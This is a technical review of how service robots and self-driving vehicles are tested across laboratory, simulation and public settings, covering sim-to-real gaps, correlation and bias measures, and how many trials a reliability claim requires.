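The score rose from 35.7% to 43.18%, although the public setting created new problems. Background noise and an unstable network interfered with speech recognition, and the robot had no connection to the library's real catalogue. These findings are more useful to a developer than the change in score. A tester could now reproduce the noise and the weak network in a laboratory, but the Bottrop test had not included them.

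### Who met the robots

The original plan for the public phase was more ambitious than what took place.

| Category | Planned for the public phase | What took place |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Evaluation in practice | One or two scored runs or conversations per robot |
| Interaction | Field test with representative participants | Questionnaires completed only by the panel |
| Safety | Validation during the field test | No safety tests |
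| Economic viability | Business plan | Reflections on the planning methods, no comparison between robots |

In Munich, passers-by stopped to look or take photographs but rarely came close. In Ulm, many people kept away, partly because the panel had marked the area around the robot. The controlled tests produced closer encounters. In Stuttgart, the panel noticed that the park robot sometimes turned so fast and so far that people had to step quickly out of its way. In the closed-off underpass, invited participants helped the panel find out when an encounter became uncomfortable. The panel therefore learned more about close encounters, which matter most for safety, from the controlled tests than from the more realistic phase.

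The panel's questionnaires are also a poor substitute for answers from passers-by. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), a review of how researchers test robots that move among people, reports that people unfamiliar with robots were less tolerant of errors than robot researchers, and that the staff who looked after the robots every day were the most tolerant. These reports were anecdotal but agreed with studies of familiarity. The panel's specialists had already seen the robots in November, so they probably judged them more kindly than a commuter would.

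### The end of the safety tests

The panel ran all its safety tests in the controlled phase, including the trials with test pieces and the collision measurements. Memmesheimer and colleagues give two reasons for not continuing them in the field: the robots had not changed, and safety tests in real scenarios were outside the scope of the project. The second reason conflicts with the original plan, which included safety validation in the field.

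The first reason is also hard to verify. Memmesheimer and colleagues write elsewhere that the robots were under continuous development and that nobody systematically recorded the software versions. In Stuttgart, for example, the park robot's remote-controlled mode was fast enough to exceed the acceptable collision force. Either the team slowed that mode down before Munich, in which case the robot had changed, or it took the robot to a public park with a mode known to exceed the limit.

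Even an unchanged robot can behave differently in a new place. An emergency stop button or a bumper works much the same on any lawn, but a network that finds a child-sized cylinder in camera images of a synthetic lawn may miss it in long shadows on real grass. The panel could have repeated the test with the same cylinder on the Munich lawn, in an area closed to visitors, within an hour or so. Without that repetition, the study does not show whether its laboratory safety results hold outside, which is the question staged testing is best suited to answer.

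The decision avoided some risk, since provoking near-collisions could endanger museum visitors, but test pieces exist so that testers don't need to use people.

### Going back to the laboratory

Each German robot went through the phases once, in one direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* proposes a cycle instead. Researchers collect data in the field, search it for recurring problems, and turn these into defined scenarios that they repeat in the laboratory. The results then guide the next round of data collection.

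Researchers can use the same scenarios in the laboratory and in public space. In a frontal approach, for example, a person and a robot move towards each other in a space wide enough for both to pass. Researchers can use this definition to find and count such encounters in field recordings, and then stage the same encounter with volunteers. They can repeat the staged encounter with each new software version as a regression test, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work.

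The Munich trial supplied several scenarios of this kind. On the synthetic lawn, the team could seat two volunteers beside some litter and check whether the robot comes back for it after they leave. It could also scatter wet leaves among the cigarette butts and count the false alarms, and press bottle caps into real turf. Each test would take minutes. The public trial would then have permanently improved the laboratory's tests as well as producing a score.

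But finding out which scenarios matter takes far more data than a day in a park can provide. The review mentions a deployment that covered 1,000 kilometres on a university campus and one at Google that covered more than 3,000. At its target speed of 0.3 metres per second, the park robot could have driven at most about 840 metres in its two scored Munich runs, so it would almost certainly not have encountered a hazard that occurs once every 100 kilometres.

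Campuses and offices are easier places to collect such distances than shopping streets, but the people there know about the robots and get used to them. The review also describes staged social events, in which recruited participants mingle freely around working robots. These produce many close encounters in a short time, although the participants know they are being studied. Field studies with strangers avoid this problem, but they are expensive and suit robots that are already reliable. This is a reason to follow the stages in order for a robot's first outing, even if testers move back and forth between them afterwards.

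### What carries over between robots

Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that the procedure, but not the measures, carries over from one kind of robot to another. Between the concept and the public phases, for example, the three projects wrote a common guideline for judging interaction, with categories such as error prevention, trustworthiness and accessibility, but it was too general and too long to use unchanged. The library team used its own categories, and the panel found several of the guideline's categories hard to apply to the cleaning robots.

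For future evaluations they propose a common profile of each use case. Evaluators would justify each measure, explain how they apply it, state how far the results can be compared, and document any change or omission. Safety would be compulsory, so a good cleaning score could not make up for a dangerous robot. These rules would have exposed weak points in the German study, such as its failure to count false alarms or validate safety in public.

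There is less evidence that the procedure generalises. The same panel applied it to three robots within one German funding programme, and members of the three projects helped to design it. The procedure was workable in a library, a park and an underpass, but the study did not test whether it finds more faults than an ordinary week of field trials, or whether another panel would reach the same judgements. Memmesheimer and colleagues accept that further deployments have to validate their proposal. A second panel, without the robots' own developers, could evaluate the same machines at the same sites to show how much the findings depend on who sits on the panel.

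## Which parts of reality a test must keep

The three views differ on whether a test has to be realistic in every respect or only in some. Engineers can settle part of this disagreement by replacing one real part of a test with a simulated one and checking whether the machine still fails in the same places. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with their model car.

### Perception, actuation and behaviour gaps

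A simulator has to imitate what the sensors record and how the world changes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* expresses these as two probabilities,

*O*(*z* | *s*) and *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

Here *s* is the state of the world (including the robot's position), *z* is the sensor reading, *a* is the robot's command and *s*′ is the next state. A simulator has its own versions of *O* and *T*, and friction, noise and sensor delay make it impractical to match them exactly to the real ones.

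Lambertenghi and colleagues call a mismatch in the sensor readings the perception gap and a mismatch in how the vehicle responds to commands the actuation gap. Both contribute to the behaviour gap, the difference between what the driving system does in the test and on the real track. It makes sense to measure the three separately, because a large perception gap may have no effect if the software ignores the part of the image that differs, while a small one can cause a collision if the software could only just detect the obstacle.

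### The car, the rooms and the driving systems

The car was a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle that researchers often use in place of a full-size one. It had a front camera and a depth sensor with a five-metre range that served as its lidar. It drove on two indoor tracks. One was in a sparsely furnished robotics laboratory and had seven curves and lane edges 10 cm wide. The other was in a larger room with a cluttered background and a different floor colour, and had lane edges 3 cm wide and no centre line.

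All the obstacles were stationary. The easy course in the laboratory had two on straights, in plain view. The hard course had one on a curve and another just after it, in the car's expected path. The unfamiliar room had one on a straight and another on a curve, only partly in view.

The researchers tested two driving systems. The camera-driven system was a single neural network that turned each image directly into driving commands. They trained it to imitate 50 laps recorded in the laboratory, which gave almost 180,000 images once they had added mirrored copies. The modular system used the depth sensor, and its perception was not learned. It followed fixed rules to group neighbouring depth points into clusters and treated each cluster as an obstacle. A planner then chose a path around the obstacles.

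On each laboratory course, the researchers ran each system on the real track at least five times, continuing until it succeeded at least four times. They then ran the same number of tests in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed reality, for a total of 92 runs. In the unfamiliar room, they left out the vehicle-in-the-loop test and ran every other combination three times, adding 18 runs.

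### Failures in the four kinds of test

A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Course and driving system | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy course, lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
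| Unfamiliar room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

On the easy course, all four kinds of test gave the same result, so a team with only easy scenes could conclude that pure simulation was good enough.

The simulation misjudged the camera-driven network in both directions. On the hard course, the network failed in simulation but passed every real run. It had learned from real photographs of the laboratory, so simulated images of the same laboratory were unlike its training images, and it left the simulated track when it tried to avoid the obstacles. In the unfamiliar room, the simulation made the network look more reliable than it was. The real surroundings were also unlike its training images, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals concealed this. A safety margin could not have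 corrected the simulated results, because the error changed direction from one room to the next.

The vehicle-in-the-loop test added real motion, but the camera system still failed every run on the hard course. The mixed-reality test also used real camera images with virtual obstacles blended in, and the system passed every run. For this network, the floor, lane markings and light had to be real, but the obstacles could be rendered.

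Counting failures can also make a test look more realistic than it is. On the hard course, the lidar system failed four times in reality, with two collisions and two lane departures. Mixed reality also produced two of each, with the collisions at the same place. The vehicle-in-the-loop test produced one of each, a count that looks halfway between simulation and reality, but the car hit a different obstacle and left the lane on a different part of the track. A developer who tried to fix those two failures would have been working on the wrong part of the course.

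### Supplying the true obstacle positions

To find out why the lidar system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. They bypassed the perception software and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. They then repeated the hard course eight times with the real car and eight times in simulation, and neither car failed. The planner and controls could therefore handle the course, and the failures came from perception. The researchers explain that the obstacles appeared too late for the clustering software. They could not run this ablation on the camera-driven system because its network never produces a list of obstacles to replace.

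The lidar results for the hard course can be arranged by where the obstacle positions came from and which car drove.

| Source of the obstacle positions | Simulated car | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | 0 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 failed |
| Clusters in simulated depth readings | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 failed |
| Clusters in real depth readings with virtual obstacles | Not run | 4 of 8 failed |
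| Clusters in real depth readings | Not run | 4 of 8 failed |

With simulated depth readings, the simulated car never failed but the real car failed twice. With so few runs this may be chance, but the simulated car could also turn more tightly than the real one, which plausibly let it swerve around obstacles that the software detected late. If so, the real car failed because of late detection combined with its wider turns.

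Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the perception gap mattered more than the actuation gap, but the two cells marked "not run" limit that conclusion. The camera system's results clearly support it, since real motion alone changed nothing. The lidar system's results show that real readings matter when the motion is real, but not whether real readings would be enough without real motion. That combination is hard to test in a closed loop, because a real sensor has to be wherever the car is.

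### The distance between two paths

The researchers also compared the routes, using the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Both may speed up, slow down or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. For paths *A* and *B*, it is

*F*(*A*, *B*) = min<sub>*α*,*β*</sub> max<sub>*t*</sub> |*A*(*α*(*t*)) − *B*(*β*(*t*))|,

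where *α* and *β* describe how the person and the dog progress over time. Two parallel straight paths of equal length, 30 cm apart, have a distance of 0.3 m. Because the formula takes the maximum, a single wide swerve can determine the result.

| Distance from the real path, in metres | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, camera | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
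| Easy course, lidar | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Hard course, camera | 3.25 | 3.55 | 0.30 |
| Hard course, lidar | 1.37 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 3.73 | Not run | 0.40 |
| Unfamiliar room, lidar | 0.37 | Not run | 0.15 |

The largest values probably reflect failures that have already been counted. If one car stops halfway round and the other completes the lap, the distance between the two runs is at least the distance from the stopping point to the farthest part of the remaining track. The laboratory track measured four metres by four, so a distance of more than three metres is about what an early stop would produce. In the ablation, using true obstacle positions reduced the distance between the simulated and real lidar runs from 1.37 m to 0.25 m, partly because the real car no longer crashed.

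The easy course is more informative because every run finished. On that course, real motion brought the path little or no closer to the real path, while mixed reality cut the distance by about half for the camera system and by almost 40% for the lidar system. Lambertenghi and colleagues do not report how far apart the real runs were from one another, so some of the remaining 0.19 m may be ordinary variation that no test could remove.

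### What the motion tests found

The simulated car was a poor copy of the real one. The researchers recorded the commands sent to the real car, replayed them in the simulator and compared the results. In the tests with steady throttle, the real car travelled 2.87 m on average and the simulated car 0.87 m further. They also report a lower average speed for the simulated car, which is hard to reconcile with the longer distance if both drove for the same time.

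The steering errors are easier to interpret. The real car's turning circle had a radius of 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right, while the simulated car's radius was 0.98 m in both directions. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated using right turns only. A worn or badly adjusted service robot could have a similar bias, which a simulator built from the manufacturer's drawings would not include.

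Despite these large motion errors, the simulated and real paths stayed within 0.25 m of each other when the controller used true obstacle positions. Feedback is probably the reason, because if the car turns too sharply, the error shows up in its next position and the controller corrects it. The controller cannot correct for an obstacle that the perception software has not detected. Motion errors may matter more in an emergency stop, when the controller has little time to correct them.

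In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, almost all of these differences vanished, as expected when the same physical car receives the same commands, but braking still differed. The car stopped in 18 cm in the real test, 16 cm in simulation and 23 cm in the vehicle-in-the-loop test. At the approach speed of 0.43 metres per second, the extra 5 cm corresponds to about 0.12 seconds of travel, so a delay between the tracking system and the brake command might explain it. Before using such a rig to measure a service robot's stopping distance, testers should compare its results with a few real stops.

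### How well the blended readings matched

Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the sensor readings, in separate trials with obstacles at fixed distances. They compared the camera images using a dozen measures, including structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Against real images of the same scene, the fully simulated images scored 0.21 and the blended ones 0.93. The high score is less impressive than it looks, since most of a blended image is the real image.

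The position of the virtual obstacle is a stricter test. The researchers drew a box around the obstacle in the real image and another in the blended one, then divided the area the boxes shared by the total area they covered. A single obstacle 120 cm away scored 0.90. Two obstacles side by side at 160 cm scored 0.29, probably because the lens distorts the edges of the image in a way the simulator did not fully copy. In a corridor, people often enter the robot's view from the side, where a virtual person's position would be least accurate.

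### The 2021 comparison

Four years earlier, in *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues had compared only simulation and reality. Their 1:16-scale car drove on an 11-metre track without obstacles and only had to stay on the road. They trained each of three network designs twice, once on simulated images for the simulated car and once on real images for the real car. Every network therefore drove in the kind of surroundings it had been trained on, unlike the camera-driven network in the later experiment.

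Under normal conditions, the steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the road differed significantly. The real cars corrected their course more often and more abruptly. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulation look accurate, which is a strong argument for testing perception in a closed loop.

The researchers then disturbed the camera images with 19 digital effects, such as fog, blur and changes of brightness, each at five strengths. Of the 285 combinations of network and disturbance, 165 (58%) led to equally severe results in simulation and reality, 76 (27%) were worse in reality and 44 (15%) were worse in simulation. Simulation was especially misleading for changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation. Two of the three networks completed six or seven of these 15 tests in simulation but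 only one on the real track. Sudden changes of light disturb a service robot's camera in a similar way.

By contrast, adversarial images, which contain a faint pattern calculated to mislead a network, did more harm in simulation than in reality in 16 of 36 cases, and more harm in reality in none. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images weakens the attack. Whether simulation overstates or understates the harm thus depends on the fault as well as the room.

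They also tried using simulation to choose which tests to repeat with the real car. Of 86 runs that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real track. They measured the network's uncertainty in each simulated run by processing every image many times with random parts of the network switched off and recording how much the outputs varied. If they had repeated only the runs with above-median uncertainty, they would have needed 42 real runs instead of 86 and found 21 of the 25 failures. Repeating a random half of the runs would have found about 12.

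The method missed four runs in which the car left the track for good. The researchers report this as a 5% loss because they divide by all 86 runs. Dividing by the 21 failures of this severity gives 19%, which is more relevant to a safety test. The method could still help a team decide what to test first on the real machine.

### What 235 studies have and have not established

The 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues found that research on self-driving cars has concentrated on perception, which was the sole focus of 84 of the 235 studies, compared with 21 for actuation. In 132 studies, the researchers compared simulated results with matching real ones. There is now little doubt that a gap exists between simulation and reality, and engineers have many ways to measure it.

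It is much less clear when the gap changes the result of a test. A difference in sensor readings affects the result only if it changes the vehicle's behaviour enough to turn a pass into a fail or the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a better image may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error may reverse the result of a test near the braking limit. They sorted the measurements into four groups: sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one group, and only three used measurements from all four. Even those studies did not necessarily trace a difference from the sensor to the test result.

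The model-car experiment goes further than most because its ablation links the lidar system's failures to perception. But the image comparisons came from separate trials, so they do not show how far similarity can fall before a car starts to fail. The mapping study calls for experiments that vary the differences separately and together, to show when their effects add up and when they cancel out.

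It also recommends that researchers publish how often a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and how often the reverse happens. The first error, false confidence, is more dangerous for a service robot's safety function, so a tester may choose stricter limits in simulation and accept more false alarms, but should report how many there are.

### From a model car to a service robot

In some respects the model car resembles a cleaning robot more than a real car. It drove indoors, usually slower than a person walks, and it had a camera and a depth sensor, like the park robot in Munich. But the test had few runs and no people or other moving objects, and a heavy sweeping machine on wet stone may slide in ways that a toy car on a dry floor would not. Among the 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only one that investigated whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for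 a full-size one.

A less obvious limit of the experiment is its choice of driving systems. Most service robots combine learned perception with separate planning software, but neither of the model car's systems did. The camera system was learned but had no separate planner, and the lidar system had a planner but no learned perception.

For *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), Gervet, Chintala and colleagues sent a mobile robot into six real homes to find objects such as a chair or a toilet, ten times per home for each method. One method used a single network that turned images directly into movements. It succeeded in 77% of simulated searches but 23% of real ones. Another used a trained network to recognise objects, entered them on a map, and let a second trained network choose from the map where to search. It succeeded in 81% of searches in simulation and 90% in the homes. The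 map looks much the same in simulation and reality, so the difference between simulated and real images had little effect on the network that chose where to search.

They also scanned one of the homes and built a simulated copy of it. Four versions of the single-network method succeeded in 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of ten searches in this replica, but in 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% in the real home. A developer who had chosen the best version in simulation would have picked one that failed every search in the real home. Scores in the replica closely matched those in the other simulated homes, so the copy was not the problem. The versions with the best simulated scores had adapted to simulated images.

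The mapping method also had a gap between simulation and reality. Its simulated failures came mostly from flaws in the scans, while its real failures came mostly from depth sensor errors caused by mirrors and television screens. Simulators usually assume perfect depth readings, according to Gervet and colleagues. These findings and the model car's lidar failures suggest that a laboratory should use the robot's real depth sensor and place a mirror in front of it, even if the software that processes the readings is not learned.

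The perception gap also depends on the network. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained a wheeled robot's navigation software in a simulator, starting from an image network that had already learned from a wide variety of pictures. In real trials, its success rate was 31 percentage points higher than when the same software was trained on real data. A network that works this well on real images after training on rendered ones may also be easier to test on rendered images, but the study covered only training. The 2022 finding that simulated images were useless for one network may therefore not hold for later ones.

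Perception is not always the main problem. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how well a simulator predicts a robot arm's success. They measured the correlation between simulated and real success rates, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. They then made either the colours or the physics less accurate.

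| Task | Full simulator | Colours not matched to the robot's camera | Physics not tuned to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a soft toy | 0.944 | 0.805 | 0.694 |
| Threading a rope through a clip | 0.901 | 0.714 | 0.832 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.905 |

For the soft toy, inaccurate physics mattered more, because the limbs have to bend correctly to fit into the box. For the block, physics hardly mattered, but a colour mismatch from scanning the scene with a phone almost halved the correlation. Stopping for people is probably more like the block task, since a cleaning robot should not touch them at all. Pushing through a curtain or picking up laundry is more like the soft toy task.

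People are the largest omission from the model-car experiment. In *ReaDy-Go*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2026) note that earlier simulators built from scans of real places either contained nothing that moved or showed people who did not look real. Their simulator reconstructs a room from a video and adds lifelike walking figures taken from other recordings. A camera-based navigation network they trained in it did better than competing methods in real rooms with moving obstacles. They did not use the simulator to predict whether a finished robot would pass a test.

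The figures in this simulator look lifelike, but a planner sets each one's path before it starts to walk. For a service robot, *T* includes how people move, and real people respond to the robot. If a robot and a commuter meet in a narrow passage and both swerve to the same side, they may do it again a second later. A test with fixed paths cannot produce this encounter, however realistic the images are.

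## How to tell whether a laboratory result holds outside

A manufacturer may want to know which of several software versions will work best outside the laboratory, or how often one version will fail there. A test that ranks versions correctly can still give a badly wrong failure rate, and demonstrating a low failure rate takes far more runs.

### Correlating simulated and real scores

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to measure how well a simulator ranks software. They argue that a simulator does not have to copy reality exactly, as long as the software that does better in simulation also does better on a real robot.

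To compare runs in a simulator called Habitat with real ones, researchers arranged tall cardboard boxes in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres in three ways and scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes. They tested nine navigation networks, all trained in simulated copies of other buildings, on a small wheeled robot with a colour and depth camera. The robot had to drive to a point whose distance and direction it knew, and a run succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of that point. Each network drove five routes per arrangement, three times each, in both the real room and its scanned replica, for a total of 405 real and 405 simulated runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

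Each network *i* then had a simulated score *s*ᵢ and a real score *r*ᵢ. The measure, which they call the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores,

SRCC = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / √[Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²],

where *s̄* and *r̄* are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if the simulated scores give no indication of the real ones.

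With settings close to those of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the networks succeeded in almost every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. The researchers also used a score that gives a successful run less credit if the robot took a detour. For this score, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of networks ranked in the opposite order in reality.

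A simplification in the simulator's physics caused much of the problem. When the virtual robot hit a wall, it slid along it, whereas a real robot's bumper stops it on contact. Networks learned to cut corners by sliding.

### Tuning the simulator to one room

Kadian and colleagues then tested 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of simulated motor noise, and kept the one with the highest correlation, which had neither sliding nor noise. With these settings, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for the route score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. The noise was meant to imitate the robot's imprecise movements, but it made the predictions worse, so the noise model probably did not fit this robot in this room.

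The new correlations are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine networks and the same room. Engineers have a similar problem when they adjust a robot in a mock supermarket until it works well there. Turning off sliding should help elsewhere too, because it corrects a known error, but the best noise level could differ on another floor.

Nine networks are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the tuned value and −0.55 to 0.75 for the original one. The improvement is still plausible because both values use the same real runs and a known fault explains much of the difference.

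The study gives no evidence about how well the tuned simulator would predict results in a second real room. The researchers ran the networks in scans of many other buildings, but only in simulation. They also warn against using their test room to measure navigation performance as such. A manufacturer could tune its simulator in one room and then, without further changes, calculate the correlation in another, preferably with networks that played no part in the tuning. It would need a good scan of the second room, since the correlation fell by 23% when Kadian and colleagues removed 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces.

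### What a perfect correlation hides

Suppose a manufacturer tests five models in the laboratory and then outside.

| Model | Success in the laboratory | Success outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| C | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| D | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| E | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The correlation is 1, because every five-point difference between models in the laboratory is also a five-point difference outside. The models also rank in the same order in both settings. But each success rate is 30 points higher in the laboratory than outside, so a manufacturer that requires 70% would accept all five models based on the laboratory results, although none reaches 70% outside.

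The correlation does not detect this because the formula subtracts the average from each set of scores. The mean bias error, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses for a simulator of surgical robots, measures the missing part:

MBE = (1/*N*) Σ(*S*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ),

where *S*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ are the simulated and real success rates in *N* paired evaluations. In the example it is 30 percentage points.

The bias in the Habitat study can be calculated from its published route scores, which range from 0 to 1. On average, the competition settings overstated the real scores by 0.10 and the tuned settings understated them by 0.05. The error in the tuned settings varied with the type of perception. The three networks that estimated depth from colour images scored between 0.08 and 0.16 lower in the tuned replica than in the real room, while the other six were within 0.04 of their real scores, so adding 0.05 to every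 tuned score would correct hardly any of them properly.

A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, penalises a simulator for ranking models in the wrong order. For each model, the researchers take the largest real difference in performance that the simulator got the wrong way round, and average these differences across models. Swapping two models that are 30 points apart therefore raises the measure far more than swapping two that are one point apart. In the table above, the measure is zero, so it does not reveal the bias either.

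### Recent correlations for robot arms

The approach has since spread to much larger simulations. For *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 virtual indoor scenes in which robots can drive, pick things up and open doors. For picking up objects, the models' scores in simulation had a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with their scores in 752 real tasks. The real results came from RoboArena, a project in which several institutions test robot arms in their own laboratories.

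The virtual scenes are not copies of those laboratories, so this correlation does not depend on tuning to one room. It compares averages over many scenes, which is closer to what a manufacturer needs when its robots will work in buildings nobody has scanned. The real scores gave credit for partial success, so the difference between the simulated and real percentages would not measure bias alone. Kim and colleagues also had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and the uncertainty for those tasks was larger. They tested navigation in 679 virtual houses but did not compare it with real runs.

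A comparison between models can depend on choices as small as the wording of an instruction. In simulation, one model trailed its successor by 14 percentage points in picking, but by only 1 point when the instruction used words that were common in the training data.

Other recent studies also report high correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight models, and the figure rose as the researchers added trials. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.91, and their simulated and real success rates were also similar in absolute terms. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a strong correlation, but its simulated scores were slightly too high.

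A high correlation between simulated and real results in one kind of test does not guarantee a high one in another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real trials, using five models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The tests changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects.

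| What the researchers changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as light and blur | 0.241 | 0.701 | 0.672 |
| Layout | 0.858 | 0.420 | 0.865 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.987 | 0.086 | 0.722 |
| Objects | 0.814 | Not tested | 0.882 |

VLA-Arena predicted the effect of new wording almost perfectly and the effect of new lighting poorly. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the eleven correlations do, so chance explains some of the variation. Correlations over four methods were also unstable in *H2RBench* (2026), which therefore combined 16 method-task pairs.

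In the comparison of the three simulators, new objects harmed the models' performance most in the real world, and changes in appearance harmed it least. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena a new layout did the most harm. A simulator can therefore lead developers to work on the wrong weakness, as the model car's vehicle-in-the-loop test could have done.

All these studies concern robot arms, mostly working at a table. A manufacturer of cleaning robots would need its own comparison of how well its robots detect people in the laboratory and in real environments, with separate results for backlight, clutter and unusual postures.

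### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If the bias is measurable, testers can subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with paired runs, in which the real robot and its simulated copy face the same situation. In the simpler of their two versions, the estimate of the real success rate is

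*μ* = (1/*n*) Σ(*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) + (1/*N*) Σ*f*ⱼ.

Here *Y*ᵢ is the real result and *f*ᵢ the simulated result of run *i* of the *n* paired runs, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second sum covers *N* further runs in simulation only. If the robot succeeds in 80% of thousands of simulation-only runs, but does 30 percentage points worse in reality than in simulation in the paired runs, its estimated real success rate is 50%.

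Real runs alone would also give an estimate of 50%, so the method is useful only if it reduces the uncertainty. That depends on how closely simulated results match real ones in individual situations. Suppose the real robot succeeds in half of the situations, and the simulated robot succeeds in all of those plus another 30%. The difference *Y* − *f* between the real and simulated results is then −1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.30 − 0.30² = 0.21. The variance of the real results alone is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a very large number of simulated runs, testers would therefore need about 16% fewer real runs for the same precision.

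If the simulated successes were unrelated to the real ones, the variances would add up to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the simulated runs would make the estimate worse. This could happen even if the simulator ranked several models perfectly, because an average over many situations can be right while the individual results are wrong. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials in their experiments, but they also give an example where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

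A confidence interval from a laboratory test is valid only for situations drawn at random from the range the testers defined. If that range contains no mirrors, the interval does not apply to a foyer full of them.

### How many runs a claim needs

Many of the tests described so far consisted of five or eight runs. If a robot fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

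*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large *n*, the bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n*. Five runs without a failure on the model car's easy course are compatible with a failure in almost every second run. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the table implies a success rate of at least 86%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter.

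*Physical AI* also notes that robot trials are not always independent, for instance when they share a set-up or an operator. After 300 runs of one scene without a failure, all with the same volunteer in the same coat, the 1% bound on the failure rate applies to that scene and not to people in general.

Small samples also make it hard to compare two tests. The model car's lidar system failed in 4 of 8 real runs on the hard course and in 0 of 8 simulated ones, which looks like a clear difference. Fisher's exact test checks how easily chance could produce it. There are 1,820 ways to distribute four failures among 16 runs, and 70 of them put all four in the real group. If both kinds of test were equally hard, the probability of this result would be

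70 / 1,820 = 3.8%.

The opposite result, with all four failures in simulation, would be equally unlikely by chance, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. If two more runs per group had continued the pattern, giving 5 failures in 10 against 0 in 10, the value would have been about 0.03. The camera system failed in all 5 simulated runs and in none of the 5 real ones, which gives 0.008, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

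Estimating a success rate takes many trials. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a rate near 50% has an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials, and about 10 points after 100. To tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%, *Physical AI* recommends about 356 trials for each version. Comparing two person detectors more typically means telling a miss rate of 1% from one of 2%, which takes about 2,300 trials per detector by the same kind of calculation.

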